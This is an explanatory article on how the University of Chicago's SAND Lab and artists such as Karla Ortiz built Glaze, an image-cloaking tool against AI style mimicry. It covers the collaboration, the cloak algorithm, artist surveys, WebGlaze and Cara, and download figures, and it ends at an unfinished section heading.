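# How Ben Zhao's lab and artists such as Karla Ortiz built Glaze

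## How did artists and Ben Zhao's lab come to work together?

Glaze is free software that slightly alters the digital image of an artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng lead the Security, Algorithms, Networking and Data Lab (SAND Lab) at the University of Chicago, which released Glaze in March 2023. The lab had not planned to work on art before artists approached it in 2022 with a problem that the researchers did not recognise at first. Some of those artists, most prominently the San Francisco illustrator Karla Ortiz, helped shape, test and publicise the tool.

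### Text-to-image models and style mimicry

A text-to-image model, such as Midjourney or Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, describes the design that recent models share. A feature extractor, Φ, converts each training image *x* into a set of numbers, Φ(*x*), that encodes what the picture looks like. A generator, G, predicts those numbers from the image's caption, *s*. Training adjusts G until G(*s*) matches Φ(*x*). When someone later types a new prompt, G predicts features for it and a decoder turns them into a picture. If the captions of an artist's work repeatedly include the artist's name, the model learns to associate the name with the artist's style.

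Training of this kind needs enormous numbers of captioned pictures, which developers got from the web. The best-known collection, LAION-5B, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION, pairs more than five billion images with their accompanying online text. According to Shan and colleagues, the compilers of such sets usually discard only pairs whose captions are very short or plainly wrong, and leave copyrighted art in. LAION says it indexes links and stores no images. The technologist Andy Baio examined 12 million of the 600 million images used to train Stable Diffusion and found that a large share came from sites such as Pinterest and Fine Art America. Melissa Heikkilä reported Baio's figures in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022) for MIT Technology Review.

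The artist in that title is Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and wizards who has worked for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in late August 2022. By mid-September, Rutkowski's name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts logged by the website Lexica, compared with roughly 2,000 or fewer each for Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo. When he searched for his name, he found pictures he had not made. He had posted many good-quality images of his work on the portfolio site ArtStation, with English descriptions that help people who use screen readers and also make excellent training captions.

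Typing a name into a prompt works only for artists as well represented online as Rutkowski. To copy other artists, someone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case as few as 20 of the artist's pictures. Shan and colleagues found that this took 18.3 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card. They use the term "style mimicry" for using a text-to-image model to make pictures in a particular artist's style without consent. The first widely known victim of a purpose-built model was the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. A Reddit user trained a model to copy her style and posted it for anyone to use. CivitAI, a marketplace for such models, soon followed.

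Fine-tuning also meant that an AI company could not end the problem by disabling an artist's name in prompts. In November 2022 Stability AI released a new version of Stable Diffusion in which prompts with Rutkowski's name no longer produced his style. Users complained on the company's forum, and its chief executive reassured them that they could customise the model themselves. One user replied that training it on "greg" would not be too difficult. The exchange appears in Kashmir Hill's *This tool could protect artists from AI-generated art that steals their style* (2023), a New York Times report on Glaze.

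Taking their work offline was a bad defence for most artists, because independent artists live largely on commissions and clients find them through the samples they post. Fear of posting, Zhao told Hill, "shuts down their business model". Many of the artists who spoke to the lab had still begun to remove pictures or upload them only at low resolution. Shawn Shan, the doctoral student who led the project, said in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry* that such measures hurt careers "because that's how they get jobs". Taking work offline also did not remove it from existing training sets. Carolyn Henderson, who manages the career of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his work. She told Heikkilä that the request was "neither acknowledged nor answered".

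### An email and a town hall

Kim Van Deun was the first artist to approach Zhao's group, SAND Lab. She is a Belgian fantasy illustrator with a doctorate in veterinary sciences who had left academia to draw. Some years earlier, while looking for a way to protect the photographs of herself on her website, she had found Fawkes, a program the lab released in 2020 that alters pictures of faces so that facial-recognition systems cannot learn from them. She wrote to the lab, unprompted, to ask whether Fawkes could also protect her art, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the fullest account of these events.

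"We were utterly confused," Zhao recalls in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. He could not see why art would need protection. The answer to Van Deun's question was no, because a program built around the few features of a face could not cover a whole style. But she also told the lab that artists were about to hold an online meeting on AI, and suggested that it join. As a former academic, she had a hunch that researchers would stay to look at a problem if someone showed it to them. Shan put the meeting on Zhao's calendar.

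The Concept Art Association, an organisation for the artists who draw the first designs of characters and settings for films and games, hosted the town hall. Ortiz, who sat on its board, told the newsletter Disconnect that when she took her worries about image generators to the association, it wanted to hold a town hall at once. She recruited Abhishek Gupta, a machine-learning expert of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and said he was horrified when she showed him what she had gathered about the training data.

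More than 500 artists joined the call that Zhao attended, according to Communications of the ACM. Ortiz showed them a chart of the main companies and their data sources. She described the commercial use of LAION's collection as "data laundering", a way to make feeding copyrighted and private work to a model look legal. Rutkowski spoke about the counterfeits that carried his name.

When questions opened, Zhao was first in line. He described Fawkes, offered the lab's help and suggested some ideas. One was a tool that would turn art into digital junk once a scraper had put it in a data set. Another would track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. Ortiz said she would love a tool that made sure "bananas would come out" when anyone used her name as a prompt.

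A tracking tool is useful only if AI companies open their records and agree to pay, while a tool that spoils the copy works without their cooperation. Glaze spoils the copy, though more mildly than Ortiz imagined, because the AI still produces a picture, but in a different style. According to Chicago magazine's account of the recording, Zhao had proposed the junk-making tool before Ortiz joked about bananas, so the idea was not hers alone. Zhao recalls asking her after the call whether she would use something that could disrupt the process, and getting "a resounding yes".

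### What the dates leave open

Van Deun's email and the meeting it led to are both hard to date, even though a recording of the meeting is on YouTube. Chicago magazine dates the email to June 2022, while Shan and colleagues write that artists reached out in September. The Scientific American podcast episode *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence* dates the first messages to 2023, which does not fit the lab's own timeline and is probably a mistake. June and September are easier to reconcile. Zhao says a few months passed between the puzzling email and his decision that fall to write back, so the lab may be counting from the start of the real conversation. A June email would also predate the public release of Stable Diffusion, which would help explain why it baffled the lab.

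The date of the town hall is harder to establish because the sources disagree. Shan, Cryan and colleagues' conference slides on *Glaze* place it in November 2022. Chicago magazine puts it "four months" before the March release, which also implies November. Ortiz remembers it happening in early September.

Some scattered evidence favours her memory. The illustrator Steven Zapata uploaded a video essay, *The End of Art* (2022), on 17 October, and its description recommends the association's "recent AI town hall video". But the surviving copy of the description dates from December, and Zapata could have added the line in between. In *How are people feeling about Art AI?*, a thread on an illustrators' forum, one member links to a recording of a town hall hosted by Ortiz. The next post shares, as fresh news, a 1 September story about an AI picture that won a prize at a state fair, though the posts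 themselves are undated. *Karla Ortiz (& Friends) and Dave McKean On AI* (2022), a Muddy Colors blog post of 5 December, says Ortiz hosted the meeting "earlier this year", which would be an odd but possible way to describe something a few weeks old.

There may have been more than one meeting. Shan and colleagues write of "town halls" in the plural, so Ortiz could be remembering a September event and the lab a November one at which Zhao spoke. The recording's upload date would largely settle the matter, but none of these accounts gives it. Together, they place Zhao's offer between early September and November 2022. The lab began work on Glaze in December, according to University of Chicago Magazine, and finished a first version in about three months.

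### Who did what

Ortiz, an illustrator, concept artist and painter, was well established when this began. She had drawn the first costume design for the title character of Marvel's *Doctor Strange*. She had also found her pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. "That data is my artwork, that's my life," she told Hill.

She and the other artists gave the project knowledge and contacts that a computer science lab does not have. They told the researchers what image generators had already done to them and their colleagues, and how much visible change an artist would accept in a finished picture. They also passed the lab's questionnaires on to members of the Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild, so a university group with no standing in the art world heard from more than 1,100 artists within weeks. Zhao told the student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, that many researchers, including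 his own group in the past, would have offered a technical solution to the technical problem and stopped there.

Ortiz also gave the lab her entire catalogue for testing. This took considerable trust, because testing Glaze means training a model to imitate a real artist, with and without protection, and comparing the results. She was letting the lab do with her permission what she objected to others doing without it. The lab also needed her opinion, because whether a model has captured a painter's style is a matter of judgement. When Shan and colleagues explain why they relied on artists to rate the results, their sample question is whether an AI picture has successfully mimicked "Karla's painting style". By then she was also suing several of the companies involved.

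Shan wrote the Glaze algorithm, though press coverage tends to focus on Zhao and Ortiz. He had joined the lab as an undergraduate, after hearing Zhao lecture in 2017 and emailing to ask for work, and had helped develop Fawkes. He is the first author of the *Glaze* paper. His co-authors are Zheng, Zhao, the assistant professor Rana Hanocka, and Jenna Cryan and Emily Wenger, who were doctoral students at the time.

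The group of artists was even larger. In their slides, Shan and colleagues credit Ortiz and Van Deun along with Sarah Andersen, Oscar Araya, Edit Ballai, Autum Beverly, Nathan Fowkes, Eveline Fröhlich, Lyndsey Gallant, Katharina Jahn, Harry Jiang, Jon Lam, Kat Loveland, William Saltzstein, Reid Southen and Jingna Zhang, "and more". Andersen, a cartoonist, had reported that AI models could imitate her drawings. Fowkes's paintings appear in the lab's demonstrations beside those of Monet and Van Gogh. A later slide adds Eva Toorenent and Kelly McKernan, a painter with more than 50 works in LAION-5B. Artists also helped design the app's interface and helped with a YouTube video, though the slides do not show who did what. Another illustrator, Mignon Zakuga, took part in the beta testing.

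### Release

The paper and Hill's report both appeared in February 2023, before the software was available to the public. Rutkowski told Hill that he planned to use it. On 15 March Ortiz posted an image of a new oil painting, *Musa Victoriosa* ("Victorious Muse"), and announced that the app was out. The painting, which now hangs in SAND Lab, was the first that anyone had released under Glaze. Kotaku reproduced her post, in which she wrote that it might be the most important oil painting she had made. The next day Thacker (2023), in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*, reported on the computer-graphics site CG Channel that the beta version was free to download.

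The artists and the lab continued to appear together. On 28 October 2023 Ortiz and Zhao sat on a panel about Glaze at LightBox Expo, an event for working artists, with Lam, Zapata and the artist Mia Araujo. The programme listed both the tool's design and its limitations as topics. A year later Zhao travelled to Pasadena to accept a Community Impact Award for the lab from the Concept Art Association, whose town hall he had earlier joined because he happened to be free that day.

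## How does Glaze work, and what did artists decide about it?

Van Deun had asked whether Fawkes could protect her drawings. Like Glaze, Fawkes adds a small computed change, called a cloak, to an image. Its method failed on art, and the reason it failed led the lab to the design of Glaze. The mathematics did not settle how much visible change to a picture is worth accepting in return for protection, so the lab asked artists.

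### Why a cloak made for faces failed on paintings

A face-recognition model only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly encode identity, and a tiny change to a photograph can shift them a long way. A text-to-image model has to rebuild a whole picture from its features, so they also record objects, positions, colours and style. A Fawkes-type cloak alters all of these. Much of the change an artist would tolerate is therefore used on details such as the position of a tree, and too little is left to disguise the style.

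Shan and colleagues tested this by adapting Fawkes and two similar programs to art. They gave Fawkes the same feature extractor as Glaze and had it push each artwork towards a random work by someone else. LowKey, also designed for faces, pushed the features away from their original values in any direction. PhotoGuard, designed to block AI editing of images, shrank the features towards zero. All three had the same limit on visible change as Glaze. Fawkes did best, with a success rate of only 41.0% in artists' ratings.

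The lab wanted to change only the features that carry style, but nobody knows how to pick them out. Impressionism probably depends more on colour and cubism more on shape, and one painter's style can appear differently from picture to picture. The lab worked around this with style transfer, an existing technique that redraws a picture in another style while keeping its subject. If a program redraws a harbour scene in the manner of Van Gogh, both pictures show the same harbour, so the differences between their features are mostly differences of style. In the University of Chicago's account of the project, Zhao described this as "letting the model teach us" which parts of an image matter most to style.

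### Computing a cloak

Glaze first chooses a target style. In the experiments, it had 1,119 candidates from the artists and genres in WikiArt, a public collection of paintings. For each candidate, it takes a few images, finds the centre of their features, and measures the distance to the centre for the user's own work. It keeps the candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance and picks one at random. A target too close to the artist's own style would be useless. If an Impressionist's work were cloaked as Fauvist, for example, most people might not be able to tell the imitations from the artist's real work. Zhao told TechCrunch that the lab looks for publicly known styles to avoid infringing on any single artist's style. Protection is strongest if an artist keeps the same target for every picture.

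Next, Glaze makes a copy of the artwork in a different style to guide its defence. It can make this copy with Stable Diffusion, the same model that threatens the artist. The artist never posts the copy.

Glaze then computes the cloak by solving this problem:

minimise over δₓ: Dist( Φ(*x* + δₓ), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)) ), subject to |δₓ| < *p*

- *x* is the original artwork, and δₓ is the cloak for that artwork.
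- Ω(*x*, *T*) is the copy of *x* redrawn in the target style *T*.
- Φ is the model's feature extractor.
- Dist is the distance between two sets of features.
- |δₓ| is the amount of change that a viewer would perceive, and *p*, the perturbation budget, is the limit on it.

Glaze searches for the change, or cloak, that brings the artwork's features as close as possible to those of the restyled copy while keeping the artwork nearly the same to a person's eye. Shan and colleagues measure visible change with LPIPS, a standard score for how different two images look to people. The score has no everyday unit, but at *p* = 0.2 the cloak is easy to see.

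The program enforces the limit by adding a penalty, α × max(LPIPS(δₓ) − *p*, 0), to the squared distance between the features. The penalty is zero until the visible change reaches *p*, then grows at a rate set by α. The program adjusts the cloak over 500 steps to minimize the total.

A model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures learns to connect the artist's name with features partway towards *T*, so its imitations come out as what Zhao called "some sort of hybrid". They rarely need to reach *T* for the cloak to work. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a partial shift shows up in the picture, perhaps as thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realist portrait. A face-recognition model, by contrast, gives one name or another, and a weakened cloak often leaves its answer unchanged.

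When Shan and colleagues ran an automatic captioning program on cloaked pictures, it still described their subjects correctly, which is some evidence that the cloak mainly affects style. Zhao said that some pictures, such as an architectural sketch that is nearly all white space and black line, leave little room for the changes and are much harder to cloak than a richly textured oil painting.

### What the surveys asked and found

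The lab ran its first survey in January 2023 with 1,156 artists, whom it reached through its collaborators' professional networks. The artists gave their views of AI art, looked at cloaked pictures and rated attempts at mimicry. In a follow-up survey, 151 volunteers from the first group took longer tests, which included cases where the imitator had some advantage.

For the opinion questions, Shan and colleagues give a different total of 1,207 respondents. Of these, 46% were full-time artists, 50% were part-time or freelance, and 4% were members of the art community who were not artists. They do not explain the difference between the totals, but it is 51 people, or 4.2% of 1,207, so the smaller total probably leaves out the non-artists. Among the artists, 62% had five years' experience or less.

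About 97% of the artists surveyed thought AI mimicry would reduce job security for some artists, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. Nearly a quarter (24%) said it had already affected their own job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. More than 95% posted their work online. Of those, 53% expected to reduce or remove it if they had not already, and 55% of that group believed doing so would significantly hurt their careers.

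The researchers were surprised that many artists objected less to AI art itself than to companies taking existing work without permission or payment. One respondent wrote that if artists gave permission and were paid, "I would have no problem". Glaze fits that complaint fairly well, because it interferes with training on an artist's pictures but doesn't stop people from generating other images.

### How much change would artists accept?

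To choose *p*, the lab needed to know how well each level of cloaking worked and whether anyone would use it. To test how well it worked, the lab mimicked artists' styles itself. Four working artists each lent 26 to 34 private pieces, which the researchers checked against public training sets to make sure that no model had already been trained on them. They added historical painters from WikiArt, fine-tuned models on each artist's work with and without cloaks, and generated imitations. Raters saw four originals beside four imitations and scored Glaze's protection on a five-point scale. The artist-rated protection success is the share who chose one of the top two answers, "successful" or "very successful".

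That share was 4.6% with no cloak, 93.3% at *p* = 0.05, 95.9% at 0.1, and 96.1% at 0.2, so raising *p* above 0.05 added little.

Each artist in the first survey also looked at three random pairs of original and cloaked pictures and said whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. More than 92% were willing at *p* = 0.05, but only about 33% at 0.2. For every 100 artists, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.2 would make about 59 unwilling to post the picture and convince about three more raters that the protection worked. Lowering *p* to 0.03 raised willingness only to 94.3%. The lab used 0.05 in its main experiments because most artists would tolerate it.

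A third of respondents would accept a cloak anyone could see. Over 80% said they already used cruder methods such as watermarks or low-resolution images, and one wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." But they were answering a questionnaire about randomly chosen pictures, and an artist may accept less change to a painting that took a month. The released software lets users choose a stronger or weaker setting.

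Most artists had unprotected work online before Glaze existed, so the lab tested what happens when an imitator has both cloaked and uncloaked pictures. With only a quarter of the training pictures cloaked, 87.2% of raters still called the protection successful. In the survey, over 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total in the next year. If they cloaked everything new, at least a fifth of their online work would be protected after a year, close to the quarter tested though possibly below it. An artist with decades of pictures in circulation would need much longer to reach a quarter.

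### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Shan and colleagues considered the artists' ratings the only reliable measure, but they also used an automated score. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort each imitation into one of 40 genres, and counted Glaze as successful when the artist's real genre was missing from CLIP's top three results. Glaze scored 96.0% at *p* = 0.05, close to the figure from the artists' ratings. But work by two painters in the same genre can look nothing alike, and CLIP does not detect when an imitation is simply bad.

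The artists who judged the results had a stake in the answer, because Glaze is meant to serve them. The questionnaire spread through groups that were already campaigning against AI art. The lab offered to pay everyone, and many refused the money, which suggests goodwill towards the project as well as generosity. The follow-up group had volunteered twice. These are better reasons to doubt the exact percentages, and to doubt that the opinion figures describe artists in general, than to dismiss the jump from 4.6% to 93.3%. Bias doesn't easily explain that jump, because the same sort of people judged both conditions.

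A more recent survey, *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), has similar results and some of the same problems. It covered 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, most of whom had to submit evidence such as a portfolio. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI. Three-quarters said it had reduced their job security or the stability of their client base, and 54% said it had lowered their income. These artists were reporting harm they had experienced, whereas most of the 2023 figures were predictions. But the researchers again began recruiting through their own contacts, and they acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on work may attract people with strong complaints. Harry Jiang, the first author, is also an illustrator and probably the Harry Jiang whom the lab credits among Glaze's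 helpers, so the two surveys may not be fully independent.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because artists tended to call the protection successful whenever the imitation was poor, even if the cloak had not moved it into another style. The lab tested DALL·E-mega, a weaker open model, alongside Stable Diffusion. About 30% of raters said the protection had worked on DALL·E-mega even when no cloak had been used, presumably because the pictures were bad.

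Scoring it this way is defensible, since a client who wants a particular artist's look will not settle for a botched version. But the lab's Glaze website lists low-quality copies among the harms of mimicry because they dilute an artist's reputation. A failed imitation can still circulate under the artist's name. The 93.3% figure therefore measures how often raters thought an imitator had failed to produce a usable copy, not just how often Glaze hid the style. The figure also comes from the version tested in early 2023. A June 2024 note on the Glaze website acknowledges that outside researchers have since weakened the protection of earlier releases, to a degree that varied with the style of art.

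### The check that missed the old style

After release, the lab again found that an automated measure could be unreliable. WebGlaze, the free web version that runs on the lab's servers, originally used a CLIP-based score to check whether each cloak was strong enough. According to the Glaze site's page on the service, the team realised around the start of October, apparently in 2023, that the score worked poorly for some styles. It measured whether enough of the new style had appeared in a model's imitations, but not how much of the old style was left, so an imitation could pass even if the artist's own style was still visible.

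The team replaced the check with recommended strengths for different kinds of art. WebGlaze now sorts a user's first picture into a broad style category and sets the default strength for that category. The team chose these defaults after many full tests and extensive visual inspection of the results. Users can also choose either of two stronger settings. Some early users had probably posted work with less protection than the check led them to expect.

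### Later studies with artists

If the evidence for Glaze rests on artists' judgment, it helps to know how accurate that judgment is when a question has a right answer. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) tested whether people and software could tell human art from AI images. The team included Zhao, Zheng, Shan and the concept artist Reid Southen. It recruited 53 artists through Cara, a portfolio and social platform for artists, collected 280 of their works, and generated 350 AI images for comparison.

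The 177 crowdworkers correctly told human art from AI images 59% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 3,803 professional artists were right 75% of the time, and 13 experts with experience of spotting AI images reached 83%. Hive, a commercial detector, was the most accurate at 98% and never labeled human work as AI. The experts wrongly flagged about a fifth of the human art, often because they took a human artist's mistake for an AI's. In one picture of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the human painter had put the shadow of a window latch slightly out of place.

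Artists had worried that cloaking their work with Glaze would get them accused of using AI, but at high intensity the detector Hive flagged only about 3% of cloaked human pictures. Glaze had a larger effect on AI images. Hive missed about 3% of them normally and 32% after they had been cloaked, so Glaze could also help someone pass off generated pictures as handmade. In a separate test at medium intensity, the experts scored 83% on cloaked images and Hive scored 88%, although the experts missed fewer of the AI pictures. Adding one expert to Hive raised accuracy to nearly 93% on cloaked images but lowered it on ordinary ones. Telling human work from AI images is a different task from judging whether one picture copies another's style, so these results are better evidence of the artists' general competence than of the accuracy of their Glaze ratings.

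The lab also worked with researchers at the University of California, San Diego, on whether artists could keep AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, away from their work. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, about two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Of these, 83% had taken some action against AI, and 71% of that group used Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of the sample. The same percentage of the sample had never heard of robots.txt, the standard file in which a website asks crawlers to stay out, so more of these artists used Glaze than knew about robots.txt. The share of all artists who use Glaze is probably lower, because the survey recruited through artists' own networks.

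Over 97% of the artists wanted some way to block crawlers. But Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, most of which gave users no way to block AI crawlers. Squarespace did offer a setting, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

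## Why is Glaze free, and how do artists without powerful computers use it?

An artist can cloak a picture without help from a hosting company or an AI developer, but needs a copy of the program and a computer that can run it. The lab made the program free from the start. However, it misjudged what computers artists had, and those who worked on phones or tablets had to wait five months for a version they could use.

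### Who pays

Glaze is free because the team is "not interested in profit", Zhao writes on the lab's Glaze Project website. He rules out a business model, subscriptions, hidden fees and a startup. He argues that most independent artists barely make a living from work they chose out of passion, and that the law might take years to help them. Charging for Glaze would have most hurt people who were already losing commissions.

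Building Glaze also benefited the lab, which studies adversarial machine learning, or how people can fool AI models and how to prevent it. Zhao says the team's main goals are to learn new things through research and to do some good with the results. Style mimicry suited both goals because it was an unsolved technical problem and many people badly wanted a solution.

Research grants pay for the work. Shan and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and support from GARD, a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, is meant to make AI harder to fool. Glaze is a tool for fooling AI, but attackers and defenders in this field study the same weaknesses.

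Artists did work that a company would have had to pay for. They worked on the interface and the how-to videos, and ran advertising campaigns on Instagram to persuade other artists to try Glaze. Mayumi Nakamura Birt translated the website into Japanese, and Shan and colleagues thank her on the project's home page.

Grants suit a research project better than a public service, because users still need updates after the money runs out. On 25 December 2025, the Glaze team used the project's Bluesky account to announce a nonprofit called ETCH. The team did not say in the announcement whether ETCH would pay for Glaze, though a nonprofit could support the software after any one grant ends.

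### Why the code is closed

Anyone can download Glaze, but nobody outside the team can read or change its source code. Thacker reported in June 2023 that version 1.0 had a custom licence. The Glaze Project says it kept the code private to make it harder to design attacks against Glaze specifically.

Outsiders can inspect a good deal of Glaze, but not all of it, so artists still have to take some of it on trust. The paper gives the formula for the cloak, the measure of visible change and the way the program picks a target style. A sceptic can also run the app on any picture, train a model on the result and see whether the imitation fails. Outside researchers have tested Glaze in roughly this way.

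They cannot confirm that the app follows the published method or see exactly what the team has changed since. They also cannot easily alter one part of the program at a time to learn which parts make it effective. A researcher who rebuilds Glaze from the paper may test something slightly different from what artists have on their computers, which would make any disagreement with the lab hard to settle.

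Glaze's closed code matters less for privacy, at least on the desktop, because the lab designed the app to cloak pictures without a network connection. According to the Glaze Project, the app contacts the lab's servers only to check for updates and sends no art.

### Why a graphics card matters

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw the images in computer games, but AI models use the same kind of arithmetic. A computer's ordinary processor, its CPU, is more versatile but does far fewer calculations at a time. Glaze has to do a great many calculations because each of the 500 steps in making a cloak uses a feature extractor with 83 million parameters, which are numbers set during training.

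Shan and colleagues timed the program on artworks between 512 and 6,000 pixels in size. Computing a cloak took an average of 1.2 minutes on a Titan RTX, a high-end graphics card, and 7.3 minutes on an Intel i7, an ordinary processor. At those rates, a portfolio of 30 pictures would take 36 minutes on the graphics card and more than three and a half hours on the processor. Protecting a portfolio can therefore take much longer than the fine-tuning an imitator needs, which takes about 18 minutes.

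The paper assumes that artists have "moderate computing resources", such as a laptop. On the Glaze Project's *WebGlaze* page, the team recalls mainly picturing people at desktop computers, uploading samples to portfolios and social media. "We did not understand how artists typically worked," the team writes elsewhere on the site. After the release, it found that many artists had older machines without GPUs, and many did most of their work on tablets and phones.

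It is a little surprising that a project involving so many artists could miss this. The lab may have missed it partly because its contacts included people at major film studios, who probably have better equipment than a student or a part-time illustrator. The lab also wouldn't learn what equipment artists used by asking how much distortion they would accept in a painting.

Even artists who own a GPU may need the web version. The Glaze Project directs people to it if they have a Mac, a Linux machine, a PC with AMD or Intel graphics, or one of several cheaper NVIDIA cards, such as the GTX 1650 or 1660. Very new hardware has also caused trouble, and the team had to release Glaze 2.2 for Windows to support NVIDIA's 50-series cards.

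### WebGlaze, from invitation to email

Artists asked by email and on social media for a more accessible version, and the lab launched WebGlaze in August 2023. A server does the heavy computing, so artists need only a device with a browser.

Artists first ask for an invitation by direct message on Twitter or Instagram, or by email, which is slower. The team replies with a single-use link for creating an account. To cloak a picture, the artist selects the file, chooses a strength and enters an email address. The picture travels over an encrypted connection to a server at the University of Chicago, which runs the same Glaze program that other artists have on their desktops. The server emails back the cloaked version, then deletes both images. According to the Glaze Project, even team members cannot see them.

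WebGlaze, the web version, has one fewer control than the desktop app because users can't choose how long the program spends on a cloak. It always uses the medium setting. WebGlaze also limits how many pictures each person can submit per day and per week, and shows whether server load is low, medium or high. The team asks artists whose desktop app works well to keep using it, partly because it will probably be faster and partly to leave room on the servers for others.

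WebGlaze also requires more trust than the desktop app, because artists have to send an unprotected original to a remote server and can't check that the server deletes it. The lab has given them good reason to believe its promise to do so, but some of them started using Glaze because other people had taken copies of their work.

The Glaze Project's pages give different locations for the WebGlaze server. According to the general description of Glaze, WebGlaze runs on GPU servers that the lab pays for in Amazon's cloud. According to the page about the service, it runs on a GPU server in the basement of the lab's building, and the team used to run it on Amazon with leftover free credits, which expired after a year. The second account must be the later one because it describes the Amazon period as past, so WebGlaze now runs on the basement server. The team puts the word "free" in quotation marks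 when it describes the cost, because the university already owned the machine, though somebody still has to maintain it.

WebGlaze is open to human artists of any style, medium or level of experience, provided they do not use generative AI. The Glaze Project says AI artists "do not need Glaze anyway". The team links the invitation system to its decision to keep the service free. Opening a small pool of servers to everyone would presumably overload them.

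It is unclear how strictly the team checks who is asking. Zhao took invitations to the comics convention ECCC in March 2025. That October, according to the Glaze Project's account, he offered about 500 invitations to people attending his panel at LightBox Expo. This suggests that attending the panel was enough to get one. The rule mostly reserves the lab's computing time for the artists the lab set out to help. People who use AI can still get Glaze, since anyone can download the desktop app.

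### Cara

Artists who use WebGlaze still have to upload a picture, wait for an email and then post the result somewhere else. A portfolio site with built-in cloaking would save much of that effort, and by summer 2023 the lab had put integration with platforms on its agenda. The portfolio site Cara lists "Glaze integration" among its features.

Cara's founder is the Singaporean photographer Jingna Zhang, one of the artists who worked with the lab on Glaze. The Glaze website shows one of her photographs with and without a cloak to demonstrate the program. Through Cara, the lab could reach people who might never visit a university website. But because Zhang had worked with the lab, Cara's adoption of Glaze is not an independent endorsement.

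Cara members can cloak their pictures with the site's Cara Glaze feature instead of installing Glaze. Cara also adds "NoAI" tags to its pages, which are lines of code marking the images as off limits to AI companies' crawlers collecting training data. The tags work only if the crawler's owner respects them. The cloak is part of the picture, so it remains even if a company ignores the tags. Cara's App Store listing also advertises a detector that filters AI-generated images out of members' portfolios.

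Cara was small until the end of May 2024, when artists learned that Meta was training its generative AI on Instagram posts, and many of them left for Cara. Fast Company's *This app went viral. Now it's struggling with success* (2024) reported that Cara grew from under 100,000 profiles to more than 300,000 in a weekend. By 9 June it was approaching 800,000, according to Silicon Republic's *Instagram rival Cara faces crashes and hefty bills from user surge*, and by mid-July it had over a million users and five million images. The illustrator Abigail Larson, an early member, described the old Cara as a "ghost town". After the rush, she gained 20,000 followers in two weeks.

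Zhang had avoided promoting the site because she could not afford rapid growth. Hosting had cost about $2,000 a month. In early June the hosting company Vercel notified her of an extra charge of $96,280, because Cara had far exceeded its monthly allowance for running code on Vercel's servers. That charge covered the site's activity in general, so it gives little idea of what the cloaking costs. Zhang estimated that hosting would cost $660,000 over the next year, or about 66 cents per user with a million users.

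Cara faced the same choice about charging as Glaze had, but without research grants. A co-founder of DeviantArt, an older portfolio site, suggested letting in only paying subscribers. In a post that Fast Company quoted, Zhang said she could see the appeal, since a paywall would reduce bots and scraping. She was still reluctant, because she wanted Cara to benefit as many people as possible. She asked for donations instead, planned some optional subscriptions and considered offers from investors. Larson said she would gladly pay an annual fee but worried that a paywall would deter newcomers.

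Keeping Cara open left it exposed to scraping. On 14 August 2026, Zhang revealed that an AI enthusiast had scraped the site as a "fun project". AsiaOne put the scale at 12 million images in *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *A Cara felvenné a harcot az adatlopással szemben* that Cara got the person, a Reddit user, to delete the data, but that two more attacks followed. They increased the site's server costs, and on 23 August Zhang began raising money for legal action. Nanda (2026) reported in the Straits Times article *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that all three scrapes happened despite the NoAI tags.

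Glaze cannot stop this kind of scraping and was not designed to. It could only have spoiled the scraped copies of pictures that artists had cloaked before posting, and it is unclear how many of the 12 million images were cloaked.

It is also unclear whether Cara Glaze still worked in late 2026. Cara's App Store listing advertises the integration, but the listing is undated and may be out of date. Cara probably still offers it. An artist who depends on it can compare the posted picture with the original, or cloak the file with WebGlaze or the desktop app before uploading it.

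### What the download figures measure

The lab's first post about the release drew 4.8 million views on Twitter. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and Shan and colleagues put the total at one million in July. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2* gives more than 2.3 million as of March 2024. The program therefore averaged about 250,000 downloads a month in its first four months and about 160,000 a month over the next eight, which is still a lot for software from a university lab.

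These figures count downloads, and the number of people using Glaze could be much lower. An artist who installs it on two computers and later downloads a new version may account for three or four downloads. Others will have tried it once, found it too slow on their computer and given up. But the figures also leave out anyone who uses only WebGlaze or Cara.

In the lab's first survey, over 88% of the artists said they would like to use Glaze on their own work, but they answered before they could download it or find out how long it took to run. The later survey by Liu and colleagues counted users, but it didn't sample artists in general.

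The lab cannot tell how many pictures people have cloaked at home, because the desktop program sends back no art. It could perhaps estimate the number of active copies from the app's checks for updates, but those checks would not show whether anyone had used the program that day.

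## Has Glaze protected artists while the law catches up?

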